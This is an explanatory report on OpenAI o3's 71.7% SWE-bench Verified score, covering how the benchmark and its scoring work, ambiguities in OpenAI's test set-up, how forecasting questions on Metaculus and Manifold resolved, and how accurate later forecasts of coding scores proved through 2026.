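# OpenAI o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and the forecasts of AI coding scores

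## What did OpenAI report in December 2024, and how was the score measured?

SWE-bench tests whether an AI system can repair real software. Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues published it in 2023, and a smaller, cleaned-up version called SWE-bench Verified followed in August 2024. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved 71.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 48.9% for its earlier model o1. The result mattered to programmers and also to forecasters, who were predicting how fast scores on the benchmark would rise.

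A score like this depends on the model, which tasks count, how many attempts the model gets at each, and what software it works with. OpenAI published some of these details for o3 two months later and left readers to infer others.

### From a bug report to a score

The full benchmark holds 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source projects written in Python, according to *UTBoost* (2025), a study of the benchmark's tests. Each task comes from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, and starts from an "issue": a user's report of a bug or a missing feature. The project's own developers had already fixed every one of these issues, so each task comes with a known solution and with the tests the developers wrote for it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the procedure:

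1. The AI system receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix.
2. It edits the files. The resulting set of changes is the patch.
3. The evaluator runs two groups of tests that the system has not seen. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they check that the bug is gone. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after, so they check that nothing else broke.
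4. The task counts as resolved only if both groups pass.

The score, or resolve rate, is the share of tasks resolved. There is no partial credit, and nobody reviews the patch for code quality.

The score is therefore only as reliable as the tests, and OpenAI found many of them unfair. One task was based on a report that a setting called "copy" in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, had no effect. To pass the hidden test, the code had to raise a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers had chosen in a discussion the AI system could not see, so a reasonable fix would fail.

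OpenAI therefore worked with the benchmark's authors to screen the tasks. It hired 93 Python developers to examine 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three people labelling each one. They rated two possible faults from 0 to 3: a vague issue description, and tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three rated either fault 2 or 3. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the whole process removed 68.3%. OpenAI then selected 500 of the remaining tasks, keeping as many of the long ones as it could and choosing the rest at random.

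GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, resolved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. OpenAI acknowledged that part of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

Most tasks in the Verified set are short. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take an engineer under 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour. The other 455 make up 91% of the test, so a system could score 71.7% without solving any of those 45. OpenAI also warned that training data from the internet probably included some of this public code, a problem known as contamination.

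### The announcement

OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream on the last of its "12 Days of OpenAI", a run of daily product announcements. Mark Chen, its senior vice president of research, said o3 reached "about 71.7% accuracy" on SWE-bench Verified, more than 20 points above o1, according to Enterprise AI World's *Final Day of the 12 Days of OpenAI Brings o3 and o3-mini*. The exact margin was 22.8 points.

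The public could not check the score when OpenAI announced it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) reported the same day that only safety and security researchers would have access before the release. Willison's *Live blog* (2024) recorded that OpenAI titled the session "Early evals for OpenAI o3" and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to release a smaller model, o3-mini, around the end of January and the full o3 shortly after. The full model came out in April 2025, with a score of 69.1%.

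### What o3 had to beat

The commonly reported rise from about 49% to about 72% with o3 is correct for OpenAI's own models, but it depends on which of o1's two December scores is the baseline. In the o1 system card, a safety and testing report dated 5 December, OpenAI (2024) gave o1 40.9%, slightly below the 41.3% of its preview version. Twelve days later, OpenAI (2024) released a new version of o1 to developers, with further training, and reported 48.9%. The gain to o3 is 22.8 points from the later score and 30.8 points from the system card score.

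The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI o3 Model Is a Message From the Future* (2024) raised the possibility that the discrepancy arose because OpenAI had scored o3 under more generous rules, but tentatively favoured the explanation that the lower figure belonged to an inferior version of o1. The new version of 17 December fits that explanation, but it may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI described that version as keeping the capabilities it had already evaluated, and eight points is a large gain for such an update. OpenAI's later figures for o1 also differed, at 48% in January 2025 and 41.0% in April.

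Outside OpenAI, 49% was not the frontier. The main scores of the period were these:

| System | Score | Date | What was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.2% | August 2024 | Model in an open-source scaffold |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | October 2024 | Model, Anthropic's figure |
| Amazon Q Developer | 55.0% | Early December 2024 | Engineered agent |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.8% | December 2024 | Model, Google's figure |
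| o1 | 48.9% | 17 December 2024 | Model, OpenAI's figure |
| o3, early version | 71.7% | 20 December 2024 | Model, OpenAI's figure |
| CodeStory | 62.2% | By February 2025 | Engineered agent |

o3 led the best rival model by 19.9 points and the Amazon agent by 16.7. Those leads are too large to be explained by which tasks happened to be in the test. With 500 tasks and a resolve rate near one half, the selection of tasks gives a score a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the order of o1, Claude and Gemini means little.

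If CodeStory's 62.2% came before o3's score, o3's lead would shrink to 9.5 points. *PatchPilot*, a February 2025 paper on a rival agent, cites the 62.2%, so CodeStory had reached it by then, but possibly not by 20 December. Because it is unclear which score came first, CodeStory's does not belong in the baseline.

To work on a repository, an AI model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, prompts and repeated steps. Some scaffolds are a simple loop, while others generate many candidate patches, test them against each other and have a second model review the winner. The public leaderboard accepts all of these, so its scores reflect the scaffold as well as the model. For this reason, SWE-bench also runs a separate comparison in which every model gets the same bare command line. CodeStory spent about $10,000 on its run, or $20 a task, according to *PatchPilot*. PatchPilot itself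 resolved 268 of the 500 tasks (53.6%) for under $500.

The scaffold can affect a score as much as a generation of models does. OpenAI noted that the older GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, depending on the scaffold. This effect can be missed when a score is credited only to the model. The Algorithmic Bridge listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 50.8%, while Anthropic's figure was 49%. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) lists the same 50.8% for Agentless, an open-source scaffold, so the higher figure is probably for Claude running inside Agentless.

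### What "five tries" meant

The fullest account of the December test is a short passage in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, a February 2025 OpenAI paper mostly about programming contests. OpenAI tested an early checkpoint of o3, a version saved partway through training. Each model had five tries to generate a candidate patch, and a task counted as wrong if all five failed. OpenAI averaged the results over three trials. When its own systems failed, for instance because the software environment froze or the grading crashed, OpenAI reran the attempt until it got a valid one.

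The paper shows the 71.7% only in a chart, and the gains listed in its text give a total of 72.7% instead. That total comes from adding 8.1, 8.6 and 22.8 points to GPT-4o's 33.2%. The second gain should be 7.6 points, because o1-preview scored 41.3% and o1 scored 48.9%.

"Five tries" is the more serious ambiguity. It could mean five chances to produce a usable patch, since models sometimes return nothing, or five chances at the hidden tests, with credit if any patch passes. Researchers call the second measure pass@5. It is far more lenient than pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt. A model that fixes a given bug half the time would get credit for it 97% of the time with five independent attempts (1 − 0.5⁵).

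OpenAI's system cards clearly support the usable-patch reading. In the o1 card, OpenAI described the five tries in the same words and then explained the calculation. For each task, it calculated the share of non-empty patches that passed the tests, and a task with no usable patch scored zero. It then averaged these scores over all tasks and labelled the result pass@1.

Suppose a model returns five patches for a task. Two are empty, and two of the other three pass the tests. Under OpenAI's rule, the model scores two thirds of a point for that task. It would score a full point under pass@5, and two fifths if empty patches counted as failures. The rule therefore slightly favors a model that often returns empty patches, but it does not give full credit for a task when any non-empty patch fails.

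OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, from 31 January 2025, repeats the rule. Neither card specifically mentions the December run of o3, so applying the rule to the 71.7% score is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The February paper uses the same wording and plots o3 on the same chart as o1.

It is less certain which scaffold o3 used. According to the paper, OpenAI chose Agentless because o1-preview had no training in running code or editing files. Agentless takes a model through fixed stages, from locating the fault to writing and checking patches, instead of letting it choose its own steps. The paper names no other scaffold, but its reason for using Agentless does not obviously apply to o3. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports that the April 2025 tests of the released o3 used an internal scaffold with tools for editing and debugging, and averaged over four tries. The mention of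 five tries suggests that the December run used Agentless. Both set-ups produce a pass@1 score, so the uncertainty about the scaffold is no reason to think the December score was pass@5.

The scaffold affects how to interpret o3's gain over o1. In January 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 39% with Agentless and 61% with its internal tools, using slightly different checkpoints. That 22-point gap is nearly equal to o3's 22.8-point lead over o1. If OpenAI ran o1 in Agentless and o3 with the internal tools, much of the lead could come from the scaffold, but if it ran both in Agentless, the lead came from the model.

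### 500 tasks or 477

OpenAI did not always run the whole test. According to the o3-mini card, all SWE-bench runs used a fixed subset of 477 tasks that OpenAI had validated on its own systems. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, which OpenAI published in April 2025, names the 23 omitted tasks and explains that their solutions could not run on the company's infrastructure.

No OpenAI document states whether the December run used all 500 tasks or the 477-task subset. The subset is the better guess, because the o3-mini card appeared only six weeks after the announcement and applied the subset to all runs. The February paper refers to a "validated set of 500 tasks", but that phrase describes the benchmark, not the run, since the o3-mini card contains the same phrase and gives 477 a few paragraphs later.

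A score of 71.7% fits a test of 477 tasks better than one of 500. Solving 342 of 477 tasks gives 71.7%, but no whole number of tasks out of 500 rounds to that figure. This is weak evidence, because an average over several trials need not correspond to a whole number of tasks.

If the subset was 477, the score on the full benchmark depends on the 23 tasks that OpenAI left out:

- If o3 would have failed all of them, it resolved 342 of 500, or 68.4%.
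- If it would have solved all of them, it resolved 365 of 500, or 73.0%.

OpenAI made a pessimistic version of this correction for GPT-4.1, counting the omitted tasks as failures, which lowered its score from 54.6% to 52.1%. For o3, the correction barely changes the comparison with o1 if both models ran on the same subset. It matters more for comparisons with leaderboard entries, which are scored on all 500 tasks, but even a corrected o3 score of 68.4% is 13.4 points above the Amazon agent's.

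Testers commonly leave out tasks that will not run. The research group Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks in its own tests, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Two testers can therefore report scores a point or more apart for the same model even if neither made a mistake.

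## Did the o3 score settle forecasting questions early?

The available records contain no Metaculus or Manifold question that resolved early because of o3, despite a common claim that its 71.7% resolved several "over 50%" questions before their deadlines. The score looks far enough above 50% that a difference of a point or two between testers would hardly matter, but the question that best fits the claim resolved NO twelve days after the announcement.

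Metaculus and Manifold are public forecasting sites. Metaculus combines users' probabilities or ranges into a community forecast. Manifold users bet play money, the price of a bet serves as its probability, and a question's creator normally decides how it resolves. Most of the SWE-bench questions had only 13 to 26 participants, so the forecasts are weak evidence of informed opinion. The questions' resolution criteria, the written rules for settling them, matter more here.

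### The full benchmark or the Verified subset

The most direct test of the claim is Manifold's question *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench*, which covered 2024. It resolved NO on 1 January 2025.

The creator had asked traders whether to change the question to SWE-bench Verified. The creator pointed out that a perfect score on the full benchmark was not achievable, but would keep it unless a majority wanted the change. Switching to the easier version would have favored the YES side. The creator seems to have seen this, and suggested that the majority should come from people betting NO.

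No vote is on record, but judging by the outcome, the creator appears to have kept the full benchmark. Amazon's agent and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had both passed 50% on Verified in December 2024, so a question about Verified should have resolved YES even if OpenAI had never announced o3.

Scores on the full benchmark were much lower. Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024) opened on 24 March 2024, closed on 31 December, eleven days after the o3 announcement, and resolved at 29.4%. An "unassisted" system has to find the files that need editing, whereas testers tell an "assisted" system which files they are. According to OpenAI, the best score on the full benchmark had been 20% in August, so progress was fast, but scores were still far below 50%.

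The community forecast had a median of 30.9%, with the middle half of the probability between 29.4% and 34.8%. The forecast was close to the result but may not show much foresight. The result almost exactly matched the bottom of that range, which suggests that forecasters already knew the record and were mostly guessing whether anyone would beat it before the deadline.

OpenAI's December announcement gave no full-benchmark score for o3. GPT-4o scored about half as high on the full benchmark as on Verified, and the same proportional drop would put o3 at about 35%. A stronger model might drop less, but to score above 50% on all 2,294 tasks, o3 would have had to solve about 44% of the tasks outside Verified, nearly two thirds of which OpenAI's screening had rejected as faulty.

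### Company announcements and leaderboard entries

Some forecasting questions relied entirely on SWE-bench's public leaderboard, so a score that a company announced in a livestream could not settle them, even if it was high enough and for the right version of the benchmark. The leaderboard has separate tables for the full benchmark, Verified and Lite, and marks the runs that SWE-bench's own team performed or checked.

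One forecasting question was Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench assistance, by 2025?*, which was due to resolve according to the leaderboard standings on 31 December 2024. It covered only assisted systems and offered thresholds of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, so it had no 50% option that o3's score could settle. In September 2024, traders estimated a 46% chance of a score of at least 40% and a 16% chance of at least 80%.

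Two other markets, Manifold's *SOTA on a SWE-bench [Unassisted] in October 2024* and Manifold's *SOTA on a SWE-bench [Assisted] in October 2024*, used the leaderboard as of 11 October, ten weeks before the announcement, so o3 could not affect them. ("SOTA", or state of the art, means the best result so far.) But traders in the unassisted market argued over what counted as evidence. One posted a technical report on Genie, a coding assistant from the London startup Cosine, and concluded that the best score was at least 30%. Another called the results on the leaderboard fake and placed large orders on a final score below 15%. The market's creator asked which source that trader would accept instead.

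Genie also helps explain the Metaculus result. *Agentic Coding Strides Forward* describes Genie as a further-trained version of GPT-4o and reports that it beat its competitors on the full benchmark. If its score of about 30% had counted, the Metaculus question could not have resolved at 29.4%. Metaculus probably left the score out because it came from Cosine's own report.

Other question creators accepted company announcements. Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench without any assistance, by 2028?* began when the best unassisted score was 1.96%. In March 2024, the startup Cognition announced Devin, a software agent that it said had resolved 13.86% of tasks. The creator waited a few days to make sure the result was legitimate, then resolved the 4% and 8% options YES based on the company's blog post. Those options resolved more than three years before the deadline, but because of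 Devin's score, which was announced nine months before o3's.

The Devin decision probably would not have set a precedent for o3. Cognition had tested Devin on a random quarter of the benchmark, which gives a fair estimate of the full score, although some traders objected that a subset was misleading. o3's score came from the Verified set, which was screened and so doesn't give a fair estimate of the full score.

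The 50% option in that market was still open in April 2025, at 95%. The companion market, Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench WITH assistance, by 2028?*, still had its 50% option open in November 2025, at 92%. Neither record shows that the option resolved.

People maintained these markets only occasionally, so an option could stay open after a score had reached its threshold. In April 2025 the unassisted market still had its 16% option open, although the Metaculus question had already resolved at 29.4%. In the assisted market, a trader complained that someone should have resolved the options up to 15%, and a moderator offered to do it if someone linked to the evidence. Traders also priced the options carelessly. In the unassisted market, they gave a 97% chance to a score of at least 60% but only a 95% chance to a score of at least 50%, even though any score of at least 60% is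 also at least 50%.

### Barnett's question about OpenAI's next major model

The forecaster Matthew Barnett wrote a question that sounds as though o3 should have settled it: Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) achieve over 50% resolution rate*. An LLM is a large language model, and Barnett defined the "next major" one as the next OpenAI model to meet at least one of three conditions:

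- OpenAI staff consistently called it "GPT-4.5" or "GPT-5".
- A credible source estimated that its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations.
- More than 70% of Barnett's Twitter followers considered it the successor to GPT-4, if he ran a poll.

The model then had to score above 50.0% on SWE-bench, which the question described as the 2,294-task version. Only the first results OpenAI published for the model would count, not later improvements.

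o3 did not meet the first condition, and there is no record of a compute estimate or a poll that would have qualified it under the others. Its score was also for Verified.

The obvious candidate was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI (2025) released as a research preview two months later, on 27 February 2025. It scored 38% on Verified, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. That suggests a NO under Barnett's wording, because a model that scores 38% on the easier set would almost certainly score less than 50% on the full one. However, the question required a published SWE-bench result, and a strict reader could object that a Verified score was not one.

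Traders were still unsure in July 2025, when the market was open with a 65% chance of YES, down from 75% in what appears to be an earlier copy. Perhaps they expected Barnett to wait for GPT-5, which OpenAI announced on 7 August 2025. *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023), a Metaculus question, resolved on that date. There is no record of how Barnett's question ended.

Comments by Manifold traders show that the rules left a lot open. One asked whether "standard testing conditions" allowed any scaffold, provided OpenAI published the result. Another, who had bet NO, could not find a score for GPT-4 that would have settled the same question about that model. A third sold a NO position, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. On that view, OpenAI might reach 50% by optimizing for the benchmark.

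### Thresholds that o3 did not cross first

A question about Verified that accepted company announcements would have avoided both problems. But if it had asked whether any model would score over 50%, it should have resolved before o3 was announced on 20 December, because rivals had already passed 50%.

o3's score was too low to settle other questions about Verified. Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) needed 3.3 points more. Its title was edited to specify the Verified version, so its author had run into the same ambiguity. Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) needed 18.3 points more. A third question, Metaculus' *When will models hit 97.5% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), had one forecaster before the site annulled it on 12 November, over a month before the o3 announcement.

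The o3 score could settle a Verified question early only if the question's threshold was above the previous best score and no higher than 71.7%. According to comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, the top leaderboard score rose from 54.2% to 62.2% during December 2024. Thresholds such as 65% or 70% would therefore qualify, and 60% would too if o3's score came before the 62.2%. There is no record of a question with one of these thresholds that resolved on o3's score.

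A later Manifold market, *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?*, left out o3's score even though its rules accepted announcements from AI companies. It listed the best performance as of December 2024 as about 62.2%, and was to resolve at that figure if nobody reported a new score in 2025. The creator may simply have copied the number from the leaderboard, or may have excluded o3 because the rules required a score to be "publicly announced and verifiable" and outsiders could not test o3 in December. At least one Manifold trader did count the announcement, and measured progress in 2025 from o3's roughly 71%.

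The table covers the questions the claim could plausibly refer to, along with the two October markets. Each forecast is the last one on record.

| Question | Version and evidence | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% in 2024? (Manifold) | Full benchmark, by inference | 16 | None on record | NO, 1 January 2025 |
| Best unassisted score before 2025 (Metaculus) | Full benchmark, by inference; probably leaderboard only | 25 | Median 30.9% | 29.4%, at the deadline |
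| Best unassisted score, October 2024 (Manifold) | Leaderboard on 11 October | 24 | 70% chance of 35–60% | Deadline before o3 |
| Best assisted score, October 2024 (Manifold) | Leaderboard on 11 October | 13 | 47% chance of 15–35% | Deadline before o3 |
| At least X%, assisted, by 2025 (Manifold) | Leaderboard on 31 December 2024 | 20 | 46% for X = 40 | No 50% option; resolution not on record |
| At least X%, unassisted, by 2028 (Manifold) | SWE-bench; creator accepted Cognition's announcement | 26 | 95% for X = 50 | X = 50 open in April 2025 |
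| At least X%, assisted, by 2028 (Manifold) | SWE-bench; moderator asked for a link to evidence | 21 | 92% for X = 50 | X = 50 open in November 2025 |
| OpenAI's next major model over 50%? (Manifold) | 2,294 tasks; OpenAI's first published result | 15 | 65% | Open in July 2025; resolution not on record |

### A lost bet on 80%

At least one forecaster lost a bet by misjudging the benchmark. In March 2024, in an online discussion of Devin, a commenter predicted that an agent would score at least 80% on SWE-bench within six months. The commenter had bet on this with a friend at even odds, which makes sense only if you think the event is at least 50% likely. Devin had just raised the best unassisted score about sevenfold, but reaching 80% would require another rise of nearly sixfold.

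Others in the discussion were skeptical. One put the chance at about 5%. Another argued that 80% was probably above the highest achievable score, because a hidden test might require, for example, the exact name the developers had given a method. A company might also create such an agent and keep it private, leaving no public evidence. The bettor planned to let the friend judge.

With about a month left, the bettor admitted that the leaderboard did not look good for the prediction, but still expected a model to beat the benchmark soon. None did in time, and the bettor paid. The bettor later thought SWE-bench was so flawed that winning had probably been impossible, but conceded that the bet would have lost even without those flaws. The bettor advised understanding a benchmark deeply before betting on it.

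OpenAI's screening largely supports this view. If the 68.3% of tasks it discarded is typical of the full benchmark, an agent that solved every sound task would still have needed to pass about 71% of the faulty ones to reach 80% overall. That was still possible, since the screening was strict and an agent can sometimes guess what an unfair test requires. But the best agents were at 20% in August, so the faulty tasks did not decide the bet.

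A commenter replying in the same discussion made a more successful forecast by fitting a polynomial curve to SWE-bench scores by model release date. The curve reached at least 80% by November 2025. The commenter called the method very naive and warned that the models might have seen the tasks in training. The best reported score that November was 80.9%, up from 74.9% within six months, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

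The forecast date was right, and the bet had been about 14 months too early. But the 80.9% was on Verified, while the reply mentioned only "SWE-Bench", the benchmark used in the original bet. If the curve was meant for the full benchmark, the forecast came true only on an easier set of tasks. Polynomial curves can also swing widely outside the data they were fitted to, so one accurate date is little reason to trust the method.

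## How accurate were forecasts made after the o3 announcement?

Most forecasts from the months around the o3 announcement were too high. The highest score any developer reported on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 was 80.9%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The best-known forecasts were 85% or more. A few small groups came closer, and one prediction, for models in a simple scaffold, was far too low.

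### The AI Digest survey

The largest set of forecasts came from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. OpenAI announced o3 in the middle of that period. Of the 413 forecasters in the final ranking, 138 predicted before the announcement and 275 after, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

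The organizers recruited mainly through X and a newsletter, so the respondents were not a cross-section of AI researchers. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and that four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

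In a survey, 378 people forecast the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025. The survey form first listed the best score so far as 55.0%, from Amazon's agent. The organizers updated the reference figures several weeks later, after OpenAI announced o3's 71.7%. The median forecast was 88%, 7.1 points above the actual score.

The forecast error looks larger when measured by unsolved tasks. o3's score of 71.7% left 28.3% of the tasks unsolved. The median forecast implied that this share would fall to 12%, a reduction of about 58%, but it fell only to 19.1%, a reduction of about 33%.

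Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Of the 146 valid ranges for this question, 87% contained it, so most allowed for an error of this size. As a group, the people who gave ranges were not overconfident, though they may have been more careful than those who didn't.

SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the survey's five benchmarks on which the median forecast was too high. The median was nearly exact for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), and 20 points too low for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The respondents also underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue, forecasting about half the actual figure.

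The forecasters gave mostly sensible written reasons for predicting high SWE-bench scores. Some argued that coding tasks suit reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Others pointed out that companies optimized their models specifically for this benchmark. A third group started from o3's 72% and argued that scores usually rise quickly through the middle of an S-shaped curve. They forecast scores near 90%, where they expected flawed tasks to stop further progress.

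Epoch AI found these arguments broadly right and was puzzled that scores had not come closer to 90%. It doubted that flawed tasks had held scores to about 80%, because other analyses put the error rate at 5 to 10%. Between them, the models in Epoch AI's own tests had solved 87% of the problems at least once. The median forecast was demanding, since it required a single system to solve slightly more than that. Epoch AI thought the shortfall might be due to chance and advised forecasters as a group not to change their views much because of it.

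The organizers later decided not to count o3's 71.7%. In their May 2025 update, Binksmith and colleagues described it as the best of five attempts, which was probably a misreading of OpenAI's "five tries". Excluding the score didn't change the final answer, because 80.9% beat it anyway, but it does affect how much progress there seems to have been in 2025.

### A forecast from chatbot ratings

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark, Scheurer and Hobbhahn published a forecast based on statistical methods rather than a survey. They compared six methods. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. The researchers backtested the methods by using them to predict already known results for 38 language models from a public leaderboard.

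The method they chose for their forecasts works in three steps:

1. Estimate how the ratings of leading models on Chatbot Arena rise with release date, and extend the trend to January 2026. On that site, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The ratings work like those in chess, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a SWE-bench Verified score. A standard form is score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(R − R₀))), where R is the rating, R₀ is the rating at which a model solves half the tasks, and k sets how steep the curve is.
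3. Put the predicted rating for January 2026 into the curve and read off the score.

The curve prevents a forecast from exceeding 100%, whereas a straight line through the scores would eventually pass that limit. But the method assumes a fixed relation between ratings and coding scores. If companies train models specifically to fix software, coding scores can rise much faster than the ratings people give to chat answers.

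The researchers forecast that in January 2026 models would score 54% in a simple scaffold and 87% in the best public scaffolds. The 87% forecast was about six points too high, an error close to the survey's.

The 54% forecast was more than 20 points too low. In the SWE-bench team's own comparison, which Willison described, models ran on a minimal command-line scaffold. Two models released in 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 76.8% and 75.8%. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran SWE-bench Verified with the same scaffold and measured 76.4% for Opus 4.5. *AI in 2025* (2025) reports a lower score of 74% for both Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which is still 20 points above the forecast. The simple scaffold in the forecast may have differed from the SWE-bench team's, but that is unlikely to account for so large a gap.

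The two forecasts implied that better scaffolding would add 33 points, but by the end of 2025 it added about four. A likely reason is that developers had trained the newer models to run commands and edit files themselves, so the models relied less on the software around them.

### AI 2027 and multiple attempts

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, forecast that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives 72% as the starting point and 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, as the best actual score. Scores therefore rose 2.5 points instead of 13, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The group called this progress "surprisingly slow" and put progress across all the quantities it graded at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, so SWE-bench Verified was one of its less accurate forecasts.

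Some readers argued in 2025 that the forecast was closer than this, because developers had also reported scores that used several attempts per task. OpenAI's codex-1 reached 83.9% with eight attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached 80.2% with an unspecified number of attempts.

The codex-1 score is pass@8, which shows that the model can produce a correct patch within eight attempts, but not that it can identify that patch. For the Claude score, a separate scoring model chose among the candidate patches. If the selection never uses the hidden tests, the result is a fair single submission, though it takes a lot of compute. The pass@8 score was still below 85%, so counting it would reduce the forecast error but not eliminate it.

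People were using the benchmark to judge the whole AI 2027 scenario. A commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* took the early results as evidence that the scenario's timelines were unlikely to be met. A member of the AI 2027 team agreed that the results should push expectations slightly later, but objected to drawing strong conclusions from so few data points. They added that the team's median dates were already later than 2027, at roughly 2028 to 2033.

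### Student forecasters and prediction markets

The highest forecast was a median of 94.2% for the end of 2025, from ten forecasters on a Metaculus question that Harvard's AI Safety Student Team ran from 9 to 17 February 2025. The middle half of their probability lay between 90.5% and 96.9%, and the actual result was well outside that range. Reaching 94.2% from o3's 71.7% would have required eliminating about 80% of the remaining failures in under eleven months.

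Another group, five forecasters on Metaculus, was almost exactly right. Their median forecast was 79.8% in an early copy of Metaculus' version of the AI Digest question, from about 21 December 2024. A later estimate on the same question was 81.8%, but it may have been made when most of the year's scores were known. Five people are too few to show that Metaculus users were better informed than the survey's respondents, but their median does show that a moderate forecast was possible in December 2024.

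Manifold had a play-money market that matched the survey question and excluded pass@k scores, because human engineers cannot check their work against the hidden tests. It also had a twin market for cash prizes, which it closed early, on 12 February 2025, and settled at the prices that day. At that point, traders put a 58% chance on a score of 85% or more and 24% on the 75–85% range, which proved correct. By late October, traders in the play-money market gave that range a 59% chance.

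That improvement came largely because only two months of the year remained. Even then, traders in a separate Manifold market on the top score of 2025 disagreed. In late October, that market still had an expected value of 85.4%, with a 61% chance of at least 85%. It had only 17 traders, compared with 51 in the first market.

### When each threshold fell

The table gives the top scores after o3. Most are developers' own figures, as reported by benchmark trackers and forecasters.

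| Date | Score | System |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | About 64.6% | Top of the public leaderboard |
| Early May 2025 | 70% | Best score the survey's organizers accepted |
| Late May 2025 | About 73% | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| August 2025 | 74.9% | GPT-5 |
| 29 September 2025 | 77.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| November 2025 | 80.9% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 5 February 2026 | 81.4% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| April 2026 | 87.6% | Claude Opus 4.7 |
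| About April 2026 | 93.9% | Claude Mythos |
| June 2026 (model's release) | 95.0% | Claude Fable 5, tested by Vals AI |
| By 1 September 2026 | 97.0% | Claude Opus 5, tested by Vals AI |

The February figure is inferred from Manifold traders' description of a 2.4-point rise from December's 62.2% and from the Harvard question's lower bound of 64.6%. *SWE-Bench Progression Timeline* gives the scores for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, *Checking in on AI-2027* gives the September date, and Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* gives the Opus 4.6 result. Steel's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard lists Mythos beside Opus 4.7, which it dates to April 2026, so Mythos probably appeared at about the same time. Epoch AI dates Fable 5 to 9 June.

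Vals AI uses the minimal scaffold, and its scores tend to be lower than developers' own. For example, Opus 4.7 scored 82.0% in Vals AI's test, 5.6 points below the figure on Steel's leaderboard. Generous test conditions therefore probably don't explain much of the 97.0% score. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

These dates can be used to check forecasts on two Metaculus questions that were still open after o3 was announced. In February 2025, nine forecasters gave a median date of 29 July 2025 for a model to reach 75%. Among developers' own scores in this record, Sonnet 4.5's was the first to pass 75%, two months after that date. But some unchecked leaderboard entries were already at about 75% in July, so the median was nearly right if those count. The forecasters also gave a 7.8% chance to dates before the question opened,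 which suggests that some had not entered their predictions carefully.

Thirteen Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of 21 September 2025 for a model reaching 90%. Mythos passed that level about seven months later, still within the middle 50% of their forecast distribution, which extended to July 2026. The median dates for 75% and 90% were less than two months apart, but the actual gap was about half a year. Neither question has a recorded resolution.

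### How much the o3 baseline explains

Forecasts made after the o3 announcement were mostly too high, even though people remember o3 as a surprise because its score was so much higher than earlier ones. One explanation is that forecasters added the next year's progress to o3's score, which already included a large part of it.

The survey figures fit this explanation well. The median forecast implied that 58% of the failures remaining after o3's 71.7% would disappear. The same proportional reduction from early December's 55.0% would have produced a forecast of 80.9%, which matches the actual result exactly. The implied rate of progress was about right for a year that included the o3 jump, but too high for a year that began after it. The exact match is a coincidence, and respondents did not all reason this way, but the calculation shows how much the choice of baseline can change a forecast.

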